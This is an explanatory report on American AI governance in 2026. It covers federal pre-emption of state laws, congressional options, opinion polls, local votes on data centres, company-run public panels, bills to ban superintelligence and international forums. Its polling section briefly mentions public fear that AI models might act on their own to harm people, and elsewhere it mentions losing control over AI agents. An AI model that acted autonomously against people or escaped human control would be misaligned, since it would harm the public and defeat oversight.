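Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state law gives them 24. The state's deadline is void if the federal law bars states from setting stricter rules. If the federal law only sets a minimum standard, the state's deadline stands, and a developer that reports within 24 hours satisfies both laws.

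#### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption mainly object to a patchwork of state rules. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Representative Erin Houchin argues that fifty different laws would hold American companies back against China and do little for consumers. Another argument for pre-emption is democratic. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. California's legislators could then influence the products available to people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out, whereas Congress represents both states.

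The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, as is the argument about compliance costs. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, but the frontier laws in California and New York share their main thresholds, so a large developer can prepare for both together.

#### The case for letting states experiment

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. State laws can also produce evidence. If Illinois requires outside audits and California relies mainly on disclosure, legislators elsewhere can compare the results before they choose. A flawed national rule would apply everywhere, leaving no state with a different rule for comparison.

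This argument depends on states being able to enforce their laws and learn from them, which takes the same expertise that Congress lacks. But Congress's record makes it risky to block state laws first and count on federal rules to follow. The June draft addressed part of this risk by having the ban on state laws expire after three years, along with the federal audit and transparency duties, unless Congress renewed them. But the draft also reached beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

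### What can the new Congress do?

The next Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Trump will be president for its full two years. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an AI law would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

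Trump has resisted measures that he thinks would slow the industry, so a veto is a real possibility. Chip controls have the best chance of surviving a veto, since far more than two-thirds of the House voted for the bill on remote access. There is less agreement on safety rules. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on pre-emption. One analyst suggested that Democrats match their proposals to the legislative framework that the White House published in March, which includes protecting children and limiting electricity costs. Trump might sign such a law, but it might not cover the loss of control over AI agents.

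Congress can also attach AI measures to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. The president would then have to accept the measures or reject the whole bill. He may still veto it, as Trump did with the defence bill in 2020, partly over a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, though Congress overrode that veto.

A veto cannot stop Congress from investigating. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and they have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could also demand the administration's framework for reviewing new models, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A committee can achieve a lot just by publishing records. On 19 November, the Republican chairman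 of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing files showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. A few weeks later, congressional leaders agreed to add chip restrictions to the defence bill, although a scandal at Nvidia had also increased the pressure on them.

Subpoenas can also be hard to enforce. If an official or a company refuses to comply, Congress can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also go to court, but the case may outlast its two-year term. A company that wants good relations with the new majority may cooperate anyway, as OpenAI did in Australia.

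Democrats also have to decide who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would take subjects away from their committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and brief Congress. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what companies and officials choose to tell it.

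If Congress and the president cannot agree on a law, the states keep their authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress meets, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

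## How much direct say does the public have, at home and abroad?

Congressional committees act for the public, but people can also try to influence AI themselves. They can vote for candidates, vote on a data centre in their town, join a panel run by an AI company, or campaign for a ban. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans can't vote directly on a federal AI rule.

| Route | Who takes part | What they can decide | Does the result bind anyone? |
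|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters in a district, state or country | Who holds office | It settles who governs, but not what they do about AI |
| Local ballot measure | Voters in one town or county | Whether and how companies may build data centres there | Usually the local government, unless the vote is advisory |
| Company panel | People recruited by the company or its partners | What to recommend on questions the company chooses | No |
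| Campaign for a ban or pause | Anyone | What to demand | Only if a government adopts it |

### What Americans told pollsters

In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, according to the pollster's own summary, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

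CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which may be hard to combine with slowing down.

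A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, published in October, found a similar gap between how people see AI's effect on society and its effect on themselves. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. A third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction.

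These polls show broad support for safety rules, including among Republicans, although only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. The polls are much weaker evidence of which rules people want. Someone who thinks human control is very important may accept a one-month delay to a new model but not a two-year one. Both September surveys took place soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so some of the concern may fade.

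### Did AI decide the midterms?

Polls from the November elections seem to conflict on how much AI influenced votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar a week after the election that AI was the least common answer, at 1%, when his firm asked what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

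The difference probably comes from the questions, because a voter can call prices, health care and data centres all major factors but can name only one main reason for a vote. Cygnal's respondents also listed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. People can want stricter rules for AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

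A pollster could show that AI decided votes only by finding people who would otherwise have voted differently. The CBS exit polls found that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and still voted mainly for Republicans. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Democrats gained seats in many states, though, so he might have won on other issues. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for much stronger AI rules, guessed that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing.

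Industry money did not control the outcome of the 2026 midterms either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to choose. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Candidates also run on many issues besides AI, and even a senator who won by opposing data centres could not tell from the result what voters think about audits or compute thresholds. Voters can still remove legislators who ignore them, which gives legislators a reason to pay attention to opinion polls.

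### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on a single question. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November, voters in 10 states considered 41 measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Some other trackers counted 45.

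The results differ in legal force. In the Ohio village of Monroeville, 87% of voters opposed an ordinance to allow data centres, but the vote was advisory and doesn't bind the village. In Piqua, also in Ohio, 67% voted to change the city's charter and ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts at peak demand. Piqua voters also removed three city commissioners from office (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). In Grove City, near Columbus, any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day will now need a citywide vote.

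Residents first have to get a question onto the ballot, and officials can stop them. In Independence, Missouri, the city refused a petition against tax incentives for a data centre, and a judge agreed that the city's charter did not allow a vote on the incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that a petition had challenged, which left nothing to vote on. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* quotes the mayor pointing out that the council could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting.

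#### Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026, the city of Wilmington rezoned four pieces of land, more than 500 acres, from residential to light industrial use. Opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre there started a petition for a referendum. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35% of the votes cast in the city at the last election for governor, and submitted 1,529. In November, voters voted to reverse all four changes, each by at least 79%.

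People who would live near the buildings had a decisive say over how the land was used. Their reasons may have had little to do with the danger of advanced AI. WVXU found that Ohio voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive local officials.

#### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of about 800 people, was the only place where voters sided with the industry. Residents learned in September 2025 that Applied Digital planned to build a large data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. Michael Swartz and his neighbours needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. Their measure would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

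The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. A councillor warned that Applied Digital might try to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the town. About three-quarters of voters rejected it. Swartz, who had spent his own money on the campaign, told Thornton and Ford that the official wording was so unfavourable that he would have voted no himself (*Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*). The vote gave residents a choice, but only a year after construction had begun, and with most of the money and authority on one side.

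### What a local veto cannot reach

Many of the new limits will not affect approved projects, because state law often protects them. WVXU's reporter expects most permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead as planned. A vote against the AI industry may even help companies that already own data centres, because they will face fewer new competitors and may be able to charge higher rents.

Suppose an AI company wanted to train a new model at the Wilmington data centre, and after the referendum it finds a site in another state. Wilmington's residents have kept the land residential, which may be all they wanted. But the company can still train the same model, skip the same safety tests, and sell the result to people in Wilmington, none of which the ballot addressed.

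If enough towns refused data centres, construction would become slower and more expensive, which might delay some models. Construction could also move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites Google's announced $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia as an example, though Google may have had other reasons to build there. Cato thinks local communities are entitled to reject data centres but opposes a national ban, partly because a ban would put the federal government in charge of local land use.

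Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the two issues. In March 2026, he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) that would stop construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Companies that needed new data centres would have a reason to support such a law, or at least to stop fighting it. Congress would still have to decide what protection was good enough.

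Towns can also set conditions on data centres instead of refusing them. In the village of Perry, Ohio, a company that wants tax incentives for a data centre must now post a bond to back its promises about jobs and tax revenue. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, recommends community benefit agreements, which are contracts that can cover local jobs, investment and environmental protection. It notes that they work best for communities with bargaining power. A town could in theory also ask for safety tests on the models, but its staff would have no way to judge the results, and the company could look for a less demanding town.

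### Panels run by AI companies

Some AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research on democratic methods. Anthropic's exercise in 2023, which it ran with a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project, had a more direct effect on a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles for how they should respond. The exercise produced an alternative version:

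1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.
2. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own.
3. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those that had broad support across different groups of opinion, and turned them into principles.
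4. Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on its own constitution, then compared them.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as the model trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. The exercise was only an experiment, but Anthropic later added one of its principles, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3.

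The public therefore changed a product that people used, though only slightly. Anthropic chose the question, decided which principle to adopt, and could have adopted none.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that exercises like this leave too little room for opposition. The company decides who takes part and what they discuss, and may leave out subjects that threaten its business. In Anthropic's case, participants could propose that a chatbot be more polite or less biased, but they had no vote on whether the company should build a more powerful one. Seeking consensus can also hide disagreement. A statement that half the participants strongly supported and half strongly opposed would have failed in the third step, even if it concerned the issue they cared about most.

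Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to challenge a company's decisions after it makes them, and from outside any process it runs. They name three conditions for this: people must be able to organise, no single body should hold all the power, and critics need information that does not come from the company. A group of disabled users, for example, might need money to run its own tests of a model and an independent body to hear its complaint. Bovens's idea of accountability supports much the same conclusion, because it requires a forum that can judge the company, and a panel that the company can ignore does not meet that requirement.

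There is still a good case for panels. A random sample can include a night-shift nurse who would never come to a public meeting. Polls also reach a random sample, but they give people a few seconds to answer. A panel can hear from experts on both sides and spend a weekend on a question such as how long a company should have to wait before releasing a model. Cohen and Suzor accept that deliberation can help people deal with complex policy, and they want opposition alongside it.

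Governments can also connect a panel to a binding decision. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament then held a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. A legislature could similarly promise to debate and vote on an AI panel's recommendations. Someone other than the AI companies would need to choose the panel's questions.

### Campaigns for a ban

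The most ambitious campaigns would let the public decide whether some AI systems should exist. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The statement called for a prohibition on developing it until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

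The second condition, public support, gives the public a say that almost no other proposal does. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, people could refuse it because they did not want to live with it. But the statement does not explain how to measure public support, which might mean a poll with 60% in favour, a vote in a legislature or a referendum in every country. The statement is also not binding, so a company can ignore it.

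#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make a ban law. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several current employees of AI companies supported it. The bill would:

- permanently ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence
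- pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules
- require federal approval before anyone could put an advanced system into use
- punish individuals who broke the ban or the pause with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty"

Because the penalties are so severe, the definition of superintelligence matters, and the sponsors have described it in different ways. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify. The sponsors' later announcement, reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human abilities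 across most areas, a harder test to meet. Both documents also include any AI capable of overthrowing the government.

The pause has no fixed end, so development would stay on hold if Congress were slow to fund the new department or the department were slow to write its rules. Supporters would see this as a strength, since delay usually favours the companies. But officials and their scientific advisers, rather than voters, would in effect decide when the pause ended. The summary does not mention public support as a condition for ending it, although a later Congress could repeal even the "permanent" ban.

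The September polls do not show whether the public would support the bill. The CBS poll found that few people wanted to stop AI altogether, but someone could want to keep today's chatbots and still oppose superintelligence. The bill had little chance in the Congress where it was introduced and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless it passes.

Wiblin expects the idea to return after the next serious AI accident. He thinks "ban superintelligence" would become the main slogan, because it is simple and people understand it at once. He also expects more legislators with little knowledge of AI to become involved, and the public to be angry enough to want AI companies punished. Public pressure might lead legislators to pass a law after years of hearings had failed to produce one. Because that law might be badly written, he wants people to draft legislation beforehand.

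### People who have no vote

All these routes depend on where someone lives. Wilmington's neighbours could not vote in its referendum, even if they would have shared the effects on electricity prices. The problem is much larger between countries. When an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, foreign users lost access along with everyone else but could not vote against the government responsible. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, using export controls and treaties. This might make people abroad safer, but they would have no vote on it.

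Few countries can avoid this dependence by using their own computers. A 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the United States hosted about 75% of their total computing performance, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. These shares are approximate because the study covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance, and companies have built a great deal more since.

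Hosting a data centre also gives a country only limited control over it. Malaysia can decide whether Google may build there, and on what terms Google gets land and power. But Google owns the computers and chooses what to run on them, and the United States can refuse to license the chips. Many host countries are probably in a similar position, given the share of the world's AI compute that Goodman attributes to four American companies.

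#### The United Nations and the US–China talks

The United Nations gives other countries a formal place in the discussion. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They publish summaries of the evidence without telling governments what to do.

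The panel's report can help a small country that has no testing institute of its own. A member of parliament in Kenya, for example, could use it to question a minister or challenge an AI company's claims. But the panel has no power to inspect a company or stop a model, and it must rely mostly on what companies and governments disclose.

The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society. IHRB wrote in April, before the first meeting, that UN efforts were at an early stage and that the people most exposed to harm were underrepresented in them. Governments speak for their countries at the UN, so parliaments have no votes in either body, and an opposition party that disagrees with its government's position on AI has to argue against it at home.

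Talks between the United States and China may have more effect, since the two countries host most of the computing power. In September 2026, the American government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Other countries do not take part in these talks. If the two agreed to restrict access to their most capable models, a hospital in Brazil could lose a tool it used every day, and Brazil's government might learn of the decision from the news.

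An incident channel between the United States and China can at least work quickly, and preventing a crisis between them would benefit everyone. It is harder to justify the two countries setting lasting limits on AI by themselves. A treaty open to other countries would let them negotiate the terms, and many of their parliaments would have to approve it. That would take years, and the United States and China could still refuse to join.
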